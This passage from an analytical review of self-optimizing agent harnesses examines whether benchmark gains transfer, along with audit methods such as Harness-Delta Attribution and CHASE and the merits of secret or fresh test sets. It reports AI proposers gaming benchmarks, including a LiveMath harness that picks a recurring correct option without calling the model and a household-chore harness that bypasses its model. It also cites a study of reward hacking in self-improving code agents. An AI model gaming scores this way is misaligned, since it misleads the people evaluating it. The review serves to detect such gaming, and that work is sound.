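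The choice of tasks also favored large gains. Huang and colleagues began with 2,329 candidates, tried them with twelve harnesses evolved on other tasks, and discarded those on which better harnesses scored no higher. This makes sense for a benchmark that compares proposers, because tasks that no harness can affect would only add noise, but the same harnesses would probably gain less on a random sample of tasks. The three highest-scoring proposers were also among the four models that had produced the twelve harnesses, so the selection may have favored their style of editing.

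Huang and colleagues ran each proposer only once, so the exact ranking is not very reliable. They repeated the search with two other executors and again found overall gains, which suggests the method works with more than one model. But the proposers wrote new harnesses each time, so this doesn't show that a finished harness transfers between models.

*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) went further and tested on benchmarks that the search had never used. The same model solved the tasks and edited the harness it ran on, which began as 49 lines of code. In each of five rounds, it attempted 12 fresh tasks from each of five benchmarks, 300 tasks in all. The loop didn't compare scores and kept every edit that ran properly, so no version could be selected because of a lucky score.

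Xu tried this with four models and first tested the harnesses on held-out tasks from the same five benchmarks. GLM-5.3 gained 5.26 points on average and GPT-5.6 Sol gained 4.95. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash gained 1.93, which could be due to chance, and GPT-5.6 Luna lost 9.23 points.

Luna's loss shows how a reasonable edit can go wrong. Luna had added code that deletes old messages when a conversation gets too long. In tasks with a customer, this could delete the customer's requests, and the agent would then search for information it had already been given. Luna treated the resulting longer runs as a sign of useless repetition and shortened the history further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000. The share of runs that ran out of time rose from 6% to 31%.

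On the 29 held-out tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score over three separate runs of the whole loop rose from 66.7% to 84.7%. GLM-5.3 gained about 13 points on the same tasks, and GLM-5.3-Flash about 10. Wang and colleagues had found no gain on this benchmark after the same number of rounds, though they too started from a harness with only a shell tool.

Several differences could explain this. Xu used newer models and almost seven times as many search tasks. Xu's starting harness also had no time limits for commands and no way to shorten long outputs, so the proposers may have had more to fix. We can't tell from either study which of these differences mattered, but Xu's results make it hard to argue that a better harness can't raise scores on Terminal-Bench.

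Xu then tested GPT-5.6 Sol's harness on five other benchmarks. The average score rose from 58.5 to 70.9, a gain of 12.5 points with a 95% confidence interval of 8.6 to 16.3. Almost all of the gain came from BrowseComp-Plus, which tests search over a large collection of documents and where the score rose from 34 to 90. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain was 1.6 points, and the confidence interval included zero.

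The jump came from shortening long command outputs. The starting harness passed the model everything a command printed, and a broad search could print tens of millions of characters. On 65 tasks, the output exceeded the model's input limit and ended the attempt. With the evolved harness, which shortened long outputs, the model answered 57 of those tasks correctly.

GPT-5.6 Sol made the repair while working on other benchmarks, so this is real transfer. But any experienced engineer would have made it too, and OpenAI's own harness, Codex, averaged 71.2 with the same model. The experiment therefore shows that a model can rediscover good engineering practice and that the resulting improvement carries over to other benchmarks. It gives less reason to expect large gains when a harness already has these features.

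A later round of editing can also undo earlier gains. When Xu had GPT-5.6 Sol continue editing on a sixth benchmark, Claw-Eval, its score on tasks with images and video rose by 10.4 points, but its average on the original five benchmarks fell by 2.7. One new rule had made a category of tasks impossible. Each round of the search included 20 old tasks to prevent such losses, but that round's sample contained none from the affected category.

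### From one coding benchmark to another

In an earlier test of the same kind, Zhang and colleagues took the best agent that the Darwin Gödel Machine had evolved on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, and ran it on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. It solved 28.9% of them, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. An agent evolved on Polyglot itself solved 30.7%, so the search on SWE-bench had produced nearly as large a gain.

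Transfer in the other direction was much weaker. The agent that had evolved on Polyglot solved 24.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%, while an agent that had evolved on SWE-bench solved 50.0%. SWE-bench tasks can require edits to several files, while Polyglot tasks mostly require a new solution in one file. Repairing a large project may therefore teach an agent skills that also help with small exercises, but not the reverse. Whether a gain transfers can depend on which of two related benchmarks the search uses.

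Zhang and colleagues also replaced the model inside the agent that had improved itself on SWE-bench. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this agent solved 59.5% of 200 tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. With o3-mini, the figures were 33.0% and 23.0%. This shows that the edits also helped with models other than the one used in the search. It is weaker evidence that they help on new tasks, because the search had apparently used the same 200 tasks to compare its leading agents.

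Wang and colleagues tested the Huxley-Gödel Machine on tasks closer to the original benchmark. Its loop ran 8,000 evaluations on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and raised the agent's score from 53.2% to 61.4%. They then used SWE-bench Lite, which comes from the same larger collection of repairs, after removing the 93 tasks that appear in both sets. On the remaining 207, the agent's score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%.

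The gain on new tasks was about two-thirds of the gain on the search tasks, or 11 more repairs. SWE-agent, a well-known harness designed by people, solved 39.6% with the same model, one task fewer than the evolved agent. The two are better described as equal, which is still a good result for a machine-written harness.

In both experiments, agents write code to get better at writing code. *Hyperagents* tests whether gains also carry over in other fields. Zhang and colleagues report that the share of tasks solved rose from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, which consists mostly of tasks the search had not used.

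In another experiment, agents wrote reward functions, the scoring rules used to train a simulated robot. During the search, the robot had to walk forward. In the final test, the agent had to write a new reward function to make the robot raise its body as high as possible. The median score rose from 0.060 to 0.372, compared with 0.348 for a function that rewards only height. The evolved agents usually found that the robot should jump rather than stand tall, which they could not have learned by memorizing how to reward walking.

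In the third field, agents predicted whether a conference had accepted or rejected a research paper. Their median accuracy on held-out papers rose from 0% to 71%, but that gain overstates how much their judgment improved. The starting agent scored zero because it answered in the wrong format, and random guessing in the right format would score about 50%. A much more informative baseline is an existing reviewing agent, which scored 63%.

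### Whether the ability to improve carries over

A hyperagent can also change how it makes edits, so Zhang and colleagues could test whether it had become better at improving agents. They took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robotics and had them improve an agent for a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Each hyperagent had 50 rounds to improve the agent and could no longer change its own methods.

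Starting from agents that scored zero, the experienced improvers produced graders with a median accuracy of 63% on held-out problems, while the original improver's median was still zero. The gain came from the improvers' editing methods. Combining an experienced improver with the original task agent gave 62%, while the reverse combination gave only 10%. The experienced improvers had acquired a memory for lessons from earlier rounds and a way of tracking which edits had helped.

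Here too, the starting agents had failed because they produced answers in the wrong format. The original improver therefore couldn't fix a formatting problem in 50 rounds, which makes it a very weak baseline. But the experienced improvers had never worked on mathematics grading, so whatever helped them must have been fairly general.

Zhang and colleagues then let the hyperagents keep improving themselves for 200 rounds. Those with experience reached 64% and those starting from scratch reached 61%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Experience seems to have given the agents a head start, but the experiment doesn't show that it helped them reach a higher level.

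### When gains carry over

The held-out sets in these experiments differ greatly in size and in how closely they resemble the search tasks.

| Study | Tasks outside the search | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (Terminal-Bench) | 34 from the same benchmark | −1.4 to +1.2 |
| *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* | 10 from the same benchmark | −15 to +20 |
| Huang and colleagues | 448 from the same five benchmarks | +6.2 to +16.6 |
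| Xu | 29 to 100 from each of the same five benchmarks | −9.2 to +5.3 |
| Xu | Five other benchmarks | +12.5, or +1.6 without BrowseComp-Plus |
| Zhang and colleagues (Darwin Gödel Machine) | Another coding benchmark | +4.5 and +14.7 |
| Wang and colleagues (Huxley-Gödel Machine) | 207 from the same collection | +5.3 |

The largest reliable gains came from harnesses that initially lacked something many tasks need, such as a web search tool or a limit on long outputs. Adding it helps wherever the same problem occurs. This may be why Xu's harness improved so much on one unfamiliar benchmark and so little on the other four. It also makes a gain hard to judge without knowing the starting harness, because improving a bare harness by 15 points may be easier than improving a professional one by 3.

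The number and variety of search tasks probably matter too. GEPA wrote lessons for individual tasks when it had 12 of them, but such lessons would be much less useful to a proposer with hundreds of tasks from several benchmarks. Even so, Xu's early runs accumulated rules that held only for particular tasks. Xu then limited how many lines a model could add, lowering the limit from 500 in the first round to 100 in the fifth, but didn't test how much this helped.

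The kind of feedback can also affect transfer. *GDPevo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 24 groups of business tasks, each with its own hidden company rules. In each group, five practice tasks reveal the rules separately, and five test tasks combine them in new ways. For instance, an agent might learn in separate tasks which customers get priority and which are blacklisted, then face a case that requires both rules. Agents that wrote down what they had learned gained up to 16.4 points on the test tasks.

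Zhou and colleagues kept only groups in which practice had already raised a trial agent's test score by about 10 to 30 points, so that figure does not estimate how well gains usually transfer. The comparison between kinds of feedback is more useful. Agents that saw the correct answers improved most reliably within a group, but what they learned could hurt them in other groups. Agents that saw only their own scores wrote lessons that transferred better.

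It is less clear whether longer searches help or harm. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 workshop study, agents repeatedly rewrote programs to raise a visible score that took little computation. The researchers also tested the programs on more realistic tasks hidden from the agents. On KernelBench, a benchmark of code for graphics chips, 73.8% of the optimizations improved the visible score without improving performance on the hidden tasks. On ALE-Bench, which tests algorithms, the figure was 46.8%.

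The share of such false improvements rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Having the agents criticize their own work reduced the share on KernelBench by 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases, but it didn't help consistently on ALE-Bench and sometimes made things worse.

Huang and colleagues found the opposite when they lengthened the search for two of their proposers. Held-out scores rose steadily as they raised the limits from 10 rounds and 24 hours to 20 rounds and 48 hours. But the two studies optimized different things. The agents in the workshop study revised a program for one problem and could keep fitting it to a narrow measure. The proposers in Evo-Bench had to write one harness for 160 varied tasks, so an edit that helped with only one task would barely have changed the score.

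## Separating general gains from shortcuts and extra computing

The proposers in Evo-Bench raised scores on held-out tasks, so their gains can't have come only from rules that fit the search tasks. But extra computing can also raise held-out scores, and so can benchmark-wide shortcuts, because tasks from one benchmark share a format, a software environment and the habits of the people who wrote them.

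### An answer option that was always right

*LiveMathematicianBench* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test of research-level mathematics that later papers call LiveMath. It uses theorems from newly published papers so that models can't simply have memorized the answers. According to the benchmark's website, each question has five choices, including the correct answer and a weaker statement that is also true.

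Some LiveMath questions include an option stating that another option is correct but that a stronger result can be proved. It is probably meant to catch models that choose the weaker statement. Ding and colleagues used 35 LiveMath questions as a search set, 18 for validation and 124 as a held-out set. This kind of option appeared in 21 of the 35 search questions and was correct in all 21.

They tried three self-optimization systems on LiveMath, and all three found the pattern. Meta-Harness wrote code that searches for the option's wording and returns that option without calling the model. The system from *SkillOpt* (2026), which improves a document of instructions called a skill, wrote a skill that made the option the default answer. Lin and colleagues' system added an instruction to choose the option without solving the problem.

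The option also appeared in 53 of the 124 held-out questions and was again always correct. With the harness that Meta-Harness wrote for Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, the agent got all 53 right but only 22 of the other 71 (31%, compared with about 20% for random guessing). Most of the agent's overall held-out score of 60% came from recognizing that one sentence.

*Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (Jin, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports the same shortcut in a skill written by a different method. With this skill, the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B rose from 11.2% to 71.5% on the 53 questions with the option and fell from 52.7% to 43.7% on the other 71. Its overall accuracy rose from about 35% to 56%, even though it got worse at the questions that still required mathematics. The skill was 2,603 words long and typically almost tripled the number of tokens used.

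An average can also hide the shortcut completely. When Jin and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 the same skill, the model gained 6.6 points on the questions with the option and lost 4.9 on those without it. There were more questions without the option, so the overall change was close to zero.

*SkillOpt* reports held-out gains on every combination of model and benchmark it measured, including those with LiveMath. Ding and colleagues divided the LiveMath questions in the same way, so the option may account for much of those gains too. Reporting the two groups of questions separately would show how much, but this is possible only after someone has noticed the option.

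### A household agent that never calls its model

ALFWorld is a text simulation of household chores in which an agent types commands to, for example, find a tomato, cool it and put it on a table. Ding and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 write harnesses for five smaller models, using 50 games as the search set. The harness for Qwen3.5-0.8B grew from 66 lines of code to 503, and the model's success rate on those games rose from 0% to 100%.

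The finished harness never called the model. It had a table of likely locations for 47 kinds of object, and rules for each kind of chore. If the task mentioned cooling, for example, the code took the object to the fridge.

This agent also succeeded in 93.3% of the 120 held-out games, many of which Ding and colleagues had made different from the search games. The search games covered three types of chore in kitchens, living rooms and bathrooms. Of the held-out games, 20 took place in bedrooms and 75 involved other types of chore. The harness had a rule for cooling, although no search game required it.

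Ding and colleagues suspect that Opus 4.8 had already learned a good deal about the well-known ALFWorld benchmark and wrote this information into the harness. Common sense could explain the rule about the fridge, but the harness also relied on the simulator's vocabulary and task wording. Keeping some tasks out of the search doesn't help much if the proposer learned about the benchmark in training.

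The harness is reliable and costs almost nothing to run, but the small model does nothing in it, so the score is no evidence that the model can plan chores. The code also recognizes tasks by fixed patterns of words, so it might fail if the designers rephrased the tasks.

### Dividing a gain into three parts

To find out where such gains come from, Ding and colleagues propose Harness-Delta Attribution, which compares the starting and evolved harnesses with a modified version of each:

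1. Score both harnesses on the same tasks, and check that the gain is statistically significant. If it isn't, stop here.
2. Give the starting harness as much computing per task as the evolved one uses. This is the compute-matched baseline. If the evolved harness calls the model ten times per task, for example, run the starting harness ten times and combine the answers, perhaps by majority vote. If the evolved harness uses no extra computing, the baseline is just the starting harness.
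3. Have an AI agent look for shortcuts in the evolved harness and disable each one with the smallest possible change, leaving everything else in place. These may be direct shortcuts, such as stored answers and code that bypasses the model, or rules fitted to the way the benchmark's designers built its tasks.
4. Score the two modified versions and calculate three differences.

A human reviewer checks the choice of baseline in the second step and the evidence for each shortcut in the third. The three differences are:

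overfitting = evolved harness − evolved harness with shortcuts disabled

test-time scaling = starting harness with matched computing − starting harness

remainder = evolved harness with shortcuts disabled − starting harness with matched computing

Suppose the starting harness scores 40 and the evolved one scores 70. The starting harness scores 50 when given as much computing as the evolved one, and the evolved one scores 55 with its shortcuts disabled. Overfitting then accounts for 15 points of the gain (70 − 55) and test-time scaling for 10 (50 − 40). The remaining 5 points, a sixth of the total gain, might come from a better way of working.

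The remainder can also be negative. If the starting harness had scored 60 with matched computing, test-time scaling would account for 20 points and the remainder would be −5. Ding and colleagues prevent negative shares by counting overfitting first, up to 100%, and limiting test-time scaling to what is left. They would report this case as 50% overfitting, 50% test-time scaling and no remainder, although extra computing alone would have raised the score more than the shortcuts did.

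### What the comparison found

Ding and colleagues applied the method to 25 combinations of model, benchmark and self-optimization system, using 11 executor models. The gain on the search set was significant in 21 combinations. On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of these gains and test-time scaling for 14%, which leaves about 32% explained by neither. Together, the two accounted for more than half of the gain in 14 of the 21 combinations.

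The averages for each benchmark are very different:

| Benchmark | Significant gains | Overfitting | Test-time scaling | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (creative associations) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

The overall figure of 54% therefore depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. ALFWorld and LiveMath supplied 13 of the 21 gains, and the average share of overfitting in the other eight was only 3%. The study shows that shortcuts can explain nearly all of a gain, but not how much they contribute to a typical one.

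The SWE-bench edits were also more varied. Qwen3-4B solved 13 more of the 48 search tasks with its evolved harness. One edit warned the model when a command had failed to change any file, which would be useful in almost any programming work. Another warned it to trim a patch that added at least 12 lines or deleted at least 8, because successful repairs in the search set had been small. This rule could hurt performance on bugs that need larger repairs. The harness also made 1.44 times as many model calls. Overfitting and test-time scaling each accounted for 23% of the gain, or about three tasks, which leaves about seven tasks that neither explains.

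Held-out scores confirmed that many of the gains were smaller than they seemed. Excluding ALFWorld, the held-out gain was smaller than the search gain in 13 of 15 cases and less than half as large in 8. The evolved harness did worse than the starting one in 4 cases.

Ding and colleagues also tested whether a validation set would help. In 16 runs of Meta-Harness, they compared the version that scored best on the search set with the one that scored best on the validation set. Choosing by validation score improved the held-out result in ten runs and made it worse in six. The average held-out score rose by 8.0 points on ALFWorld, 8.5 on SWE-bench and 0.8 on LiveMath, and fell slightly on CREATE.

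The small effect on LiveMath makes sense because the validation questions contained the same option, so a harness that always chose it would do well on them. The validation sets were also small. LiveMath had 18 validation questions, each worth more than 5 points, so luck could easily decide which version scored highest.

### How far to trust the remainder

The AI auditor may miss a shortcut, or be unable to disable one without breaking something else. Either way, the points from that shortcut stay in the remainder, so Ding and colleagues treat the remainder as an upper bound on general improvement.

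On SWE-bench, the method detected no overfitting or test-time scaling in the harnesses for Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3-Coder-30B, so it assigned 100% of their gains to the remainder. But both harnesses did worse than the starting harness on the 50 held-out tasks.

Missed shortcuts could explain this, but luck is at least as likely. The two gains were only four and six tasks out of 48, and the loop had picked each harness because it scored highest. Harness-Delta Attribution has no separate category for luck, so the inflation from choosing the best version also ends up in the remainder. The significance test in the first step doesn't solve this, because it doesn't account for the winner having been selected for its score.

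The auditor can also make the opposite mistake and remove something useful. In SkillOpt's ALFWorld skill, Ding and colleagues classified instructions for heating food in the microwave and cleaning objects in the sink as overfitting. These instructions use the simulator's exact commands, but a household agent needs to know what a microwave is for. A reader who considers some of this knowledge legitimate would attribute less than 44% of that harness's gain to overfitting. The figures for overfitting are lower bounds only if the auditor has not disabled anything people would want to keep.

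A correction to the answer format can also look like a general improvement. Jin and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B on SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about short passages. An 18-word skill instructing the model to give the shortest possible answer raised its score by 66.2 points. But even without the skill, 96.1% of its responses contained a correct answer. They failed because the model replied in full sentences and the grader accepted only the answer. When the harness enforced the format and let the model correct errors, the skill added only 2.2 points.

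Harness-Delta Attribution would probably leave most of those 66 points in the remainder, since the instruction is neither a shortcut nor extra computing. But those points show very little about how well the model reads.

Format can also lower a score. Jin and colleagues gave a skill optimized for Qwen3.5-9B to a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on a benchmark that requires combining several passages then fell from 62.0% to 13.6%. A correct answer still appeared in 74.1% of its responses, but the skill had led it to fill the answer field with a worksheet of facts. So an edit that contains no shortcut can still help only the model it was written for.

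In *DarwinX*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about their own system and credit it with evolving general competence. The system evolved a harness on synthetic requests from WebArena-Infinity, a benchmark of website tasks, and they then tested the harness on real ones. The success rate rose from 43.5% to 93.0%, and they report that this result passed an audit.

The figure alone can't show whether the gain is general, because the ALFWorld harness did equally well on held-out games without using its model. The audit makes the result more convincing, as does another of their experiments, in which a harness evolved on Terminal-Bench also helped on SWE-bench Verified without further changes. A shortcut that exploits one benchmark's format would be unlikely to work on the other.

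### When extra computing should count

The self-optimizing systems often raised their scores by using the model more. On CREATE, a model must produce chains of association between ideas, and larger sets of good, varied chains score higher. One evolved harness for Claude Haiku 4.5 called the model 20 times per question, with prompts that approached the question from different angles. Running the starting harness repeatedly, with the same total amount of computing, recovered 49% of the gain.

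The other 51% seems to have come from how the harness used those calls, since varied prompts produced more useful answers than repetition did. For Qwen3.6-35B, however, running the original agent several times with the same amount of compute beat the evolved harness.

The result depends somewhat on how researchers match the amount of computing. Lin and colleagues' system raised the average number of calls per CREATE question from 1.04 to 2.46, or about 2.4 times as many. A harness can only be run a whole number of times, so Ding and colleagues ran the starting harness three times, which used slightly more calls than the evolved one. Their estimate that test-time scaling accounts for 75% of the gain may therefore be a little too high.

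Such gains, like those of the repair agent that voted over ten attempts, should count toward what the whole system can do, as long as the developers report how much computing it used. They are evidence of a better way of working only if the evolved harness beats the original with the same amount of computing. Wang and colleagues applied the same test to the computing used in the search, in matched-budget experiments on Terminal-Bench.

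Developers can find out whether extra computing explains a gain by running the starting harness with the new harness's larger budget. Checking whether the new harness uses more tokens isn't enough, because more tokens often don't help. Jin and colleagues made 96 comparisons to test skills written in a single attempt. These skills typically doubled the number of tokens, but the score changed by less than 5 points in 69 of the comparisons, and otherwise fell almost as often as it rose. An evolved harness may therefore use twice the computing but have improved for another reason.

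### Keeping the tasks and changing their presentation

An auditor can remove only the shortcuts it recognizes. Zhu and colleagues take a different approach in CHASE, their system for testing whether a gain survives when a benchmark's incidental features change. It alternates between a proposer, which edits the harness, and a second AI agent called the Challenger, which edits only the way the benchmark presents its tasks:

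1. The proposer improves the harness on one set of tasks.
2. The Challenger studies the new harness and suggests changes that might eliminate its gain, such as renaming files or returning search results in a different format.
3. Automatic checks reject any change that affects the questions, correct answers, available information, tools or scoring.
4. CHASE tries up to two of the remaining changes on a second set of tasks, then tests the more damaging one on a third set.
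5. If the change eliminates enough of the gain there, it joins an archive. From then on, CHASE rejects any harness that loses more than 5 points of its gain under an archived change.
6. After the last round, the researchers score the final harness on tasks they have kept sealed until then.

Zhu and colleagues call each changed version a counterfactual benchmark because it shows how the harness would have scored if the designers had presented the same tasks differently. They call the lost gain "gain destruction" and calculate it by subtracting the gain on the changed benchmark from the gain on the released one. It corresponds to Δ in their equation, except that a benchmark researchers can build replaces the ideal one.

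Zhu and colleagues built Syn-Ledger, a set of artificial accounting tasks, with planted shortcuts that they could later remove. Removing the shortcuts lowered even the starting harness's score from 81.9% to 15.2%, so methods have to be compared by their gains rather than their final scores. They compared CHASE with HarnessEvolve, which checks its edits on held-out tasks but doesn't change how tasks are presented. HarnessEvolve gained 11.7 points on the released version, which includes the shortcuts, but only 3.0 points without them. CHASE gained 5.3 points on the released version and 23.1 points without the shortcuts.

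A buyer who saw only the released scores would have chosen HarnessEvolve, which led by about 6 points, although CHASE was 20 points better once the shortcuts were gone. This is the most convincing CHASE experiment because Zhu and colleagues knew what the shortcuts were and had 208 sealed tasks. But the planted shortcuts were unusually important, as the collapse in the starting harness's score shows.

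Realistic benchmarks are harder to interpret. In OfficeQA, where agents answer questions about Treasury documents, the first evolved harness gained 8.2 points on the search tasks. The Challenger proposed moving the units and notes around tables to test whether the harness relied on their usual position. With the resulting change, the gain became a loss of 5.1 points.

However, the program that made the change kept the retrieved text in its original order and put each piece into a field with a different name. It didn't move any notes. The experiment therefore shows that the gain depended on the format of the search results, but it doesn't confirm the Challenger's explanation.

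CHASE rejected the harness and all its immediate successors, then tried again from the starting version. Its final harness scored 68.9% on the 76 sealed questions, less than a percentage point above the starting harness. Much of CHASE's benefit on OfficeQA came from discarding a fragile gain. On 90 questions about a separate collection of documents, its final harness scored 30.4%, compared with 27.0% for the starting harness and 24.1% for HarnessEvolve.

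Zhu and colleagues also tested CHASE on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of difficult software repairs, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the executor. The archived change put tags around each bug description and reversed the order of the fields in each command's output, neither of which should matter to a programmer.

| Method | Gain on the released benchmark | Gain after the change | Lost gain |
|---|---|---|---|
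| HarnessEvolve | 8.57 | 3.81 | 4.76 |
| CHASE | 11.43 | 10.48 | 0.95 |

These figures come from only 21 tasks, each attempted five times. HarnessEvolve's gain fell from nine to four extra successes in 105 attempts, and CHASE's fell from twelve to eleven. The confidence intervals for the differences between the two methods' scores include zero.

The comparison also favors CHASE because its proposer had information about this change and had to write a harness that could handle it. HarnessEvolve did not have that information. A fairer test would use a change that was new to both.

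The search for the change shows how noisy such small experiments are. When CHASE tried the change on the first ten tasks, the harness's gain increased by 16 points. On the next ten, the gain fell by 16 points, from 8 to −8, and CHASE added the change to the archive.

Extra computing can't explain CHASE's improvement on SWE-Bench Pro, though. Its harness used 22% fewer tokens than the starting harness over the same number of attempts. Its instructions were for the agent to plan about 15 steps of exploration and to start editing if it still hadn't changed anything after 30 steps. This seems like good advice for most software repairs.

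Zhu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a harness that survives every change in the archive can't depend much on shortcuts. One condition is that some combination of the archived changes would remove every shortcut, which nobody can verify for a realistic benchmark. Even if a single archived change removed them all, the formula's margin of error with 76 questions would be about 68 points at 95% confidence. Reducing it to 5 points would require about 14,000 questions.

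CHASE would probably also miss the LiveMath shortcut. Its checks require the questions and correct answers to stay the same, and the recurring option is part of the questions. Shuffling the five choices wouldn't help, because the evolved harnesses look for the option's meaning or wording regardless of its position. The auditor in Harness-Delta Attribution found this shortcut by reading the harness, but it might well have missed a harness's dependence on the order of fields in a command's output. Exposing the shortcut by testing alone would require new questions in which the option is sometimes wrong.

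## Secret tests, fresh tests and equal preparation

New questions would expose the LiveMath shortcut, but only until someone optimized a harness on those questions too. Some benchmark designers therefore try to prevent preparation by keeping their tasks secret, replacing them regularly or generating new versions for each test. Other researchers accept that developers will prepare, so they try to give every system the same preparation.

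### Secret tasks

ARC-AGI-2, the ARC Prize Foundation's set of colored-grid puzzles, has two levels of secrecy. Chollet and colleagues describe 400 public puzzles for training, 120 semi-private ones and 120 fully private ones. In the 2025 competition, 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries. Teams saw their scores on the semi-private puzzles as they competed, and their scores on the private ones decided the final result.

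Keeping the test set private prevents two of the simplest kinds of score inflation. A proposer can't write rules for individual puzzles it has never seen, and a team that picks its luckiest entry from the leaderboard can't expect the same luck on the private set.

To test a model that runs only on a company's servers, the foundation has to send its puzzles there, so they can't stay fully private. It uses the semi-private puzzles for these models and accepts some risk that they will leak. Anyone who relies on a semi-private score is therefore partly trusting the company not to keep the puzzles and train on them.

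Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The software benchmark SWE-Bench Pro originally had 731 public tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all of them and repaired or retired 480. In 141 of these, the main problem was that the tests required something the instructions never mentioned. Outsiders had already reported some of the benchmark's faults, which they couldn't have done if the tasks had been secret. The ARC Prize Foundation, however, checks its hidden puzzles by having people attempt them, and at least two people solved each one.

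### When secret tasks resemble public ones

People can know what kind of tasks a test contains even when the tasks themselves are secret. Chollet and colleagues argue that a model can now overfit to private puzzles if these are too similar to the public ones and the model has trained on enough public material of the same kind. They believe this is happening with both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, though they can't tell whether developers intend it.

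Their evidence is Gemini 3's unprompted use of ARC's color code. This suggests that the model had seen ARC puzzles, but not necessarily the secret ones, since the public puzzles use the same colors. Knowing the colors also isn't enough to solve a puzzle. The foundation thinks familiarity with ARC helps models, but says it can't measure how much.

Whether this is overfitting is also debatable. If the hidden puzzles come from the same population as the public ones, a high private score reliably estimates how the system would do on more ARC puzzles, however much it has practiced. But the foundation wants to measure how well systems handle unfamiliar problems, and for that purpose the similarity is a flaw. The foundation has since moved to interactive games with ARC-AGI-3.

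Research on instruction following gives a better idea of how large the effect can be. IFEval is a benchmark with only 25 types of instruction, such as a limit on the number of sentences in an answer, and a short program can check each one. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, which sets the same kind of task with 58 new types of instruction. The 8-billion-parameter version of the open model Tülu 3 scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench.

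Part of that gap comes from difficulty rather than unfamiliarity, because Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately included difficult instructions, such as one that requires two statements for every question in the text. But training on a wider variety of instructions also helped a good deal. When they trained a version of Tülu on IFEval's instruction types and 29 others that appear in neither benchmark, its IFBench score rose from 25.5% to 44.6%. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1% to 92.2% and was still more than twice as high.

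The training also lowered the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, from 33.5 to 21.3. Models trained this way tended to put the checkable instruction ahead of the user's actual request. If someone asks for a tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word, such a model will avoid repetition even if the recipe suffers.

### Questions that expire

A benchmark can also replace its questions before developers have had much time to prepare for them. *LiveBench* (2024) set out to replace about a sixth of its questions each month, and the whole set roughly every six months. It takes material from recent mathematics competitions, research papers and news articles. LiveCodeBench similarly draws on programming contests, and records the problems' dates so that testers can select those published after a model's training.

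Renewing the questions limits how long a stored answer stays useful, but it also makes scores from different months hard to compare. LiveBench began with six categories of question, and *Position* (2026), an analysis of claims about leading results, counts seven. If a new model outscores last year's leader, testers need to run the old leader on the new questions to find out whether the gain comes from the model or from changes to the benchmark.

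*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) automated the collection of software repair tasks. Its program searches GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for bug reports that developers have since resolved. It sets up a working copy of each project and checks that some of the tests fail before the fix and pass after it. This produced 21,336 tasks from about 450,000 proposed code changes. Each task has a date, so the leaderboard can flag results that include tasks older than the model.

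They also compared the new tasks with SWE-bench Verified, an older set that people had checked. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each of five models solved.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | New tasks, January 2025 | New tasks, March–April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 version | 39.7 | 21.7 | 21.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 version | 35.2 | 19.1 | 21.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1 | 8.2 | 11.2 |
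| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.0 | 8.5 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.3 | 8.2 | 9.3 |

All five did worse on the new tasks. Contamination, the presence of test tasks in a model's training data, could explain this, but so could a difference in task quality. Badertdinov and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic filters let through some tasks that are unclear or impossible to solve from the bug report alone.

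The two versions of DeepSeek-V3 are more revealing. The later one scored 4.5 points higher than the earlier one on SWE-bench Verified but 0.6 points lower on the newest tasks. Flawed tasks should hurt both versions, so some of that lead may have come from familiarity with the older benchmark. This isn't conclusive, because harder tests tend to shrink differences between models and the results vary between runs.

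Fresh tasks are also scarce. The SWE-rebench (2026) leaderboard had 57 tasks for February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 65.3%, and the tenth-place model scored 60.0%, a difference of about three tasks. The leaderboard gives Opus a margin of error of 0.66 points, but this covers only the variation in its score over five runs on the same 57 tasks. The uncertainty from having so few tasks is about 6 points.

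Scores can also jump from one month to the next. Kimi K2.5 solved 37.9% of the January tasks and 58.5% of the February ones. Kimi K2 Thinking was 5.9 points ahead of K2.5 in January but 1.1 points behind in February. For February, the organizers used new tasks, but they also removed an 80-step limit, dropped a worked example from the prompt, and started supplying the names of functions that some tests required. These figures don't show how much of the change came from the new tasks and how much from the new rules.

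But dated tasks are well suited to testing self-optimized agents. In June 2026, Andriushchenko (2026) published 860 tasks from the leaderboard, and the project adds new ones to it every month. Developers could use the tasks from all published months as a search set, freeze the harness, and then test it on the next month's tasks. The proposer couldn't have seen these because they wouldn't have existed during the search.

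A system tested on new tasks could still learn how the benchmark selects them. SWE-rebench accepts only bugs whose original fix changed between 1 and 15 files. As long as that rule stayed the same, a harness that discouraged larger changes would benefit every month, even though some bugs outside the benchmark require larger changes.

### Fresh tasks with public answers

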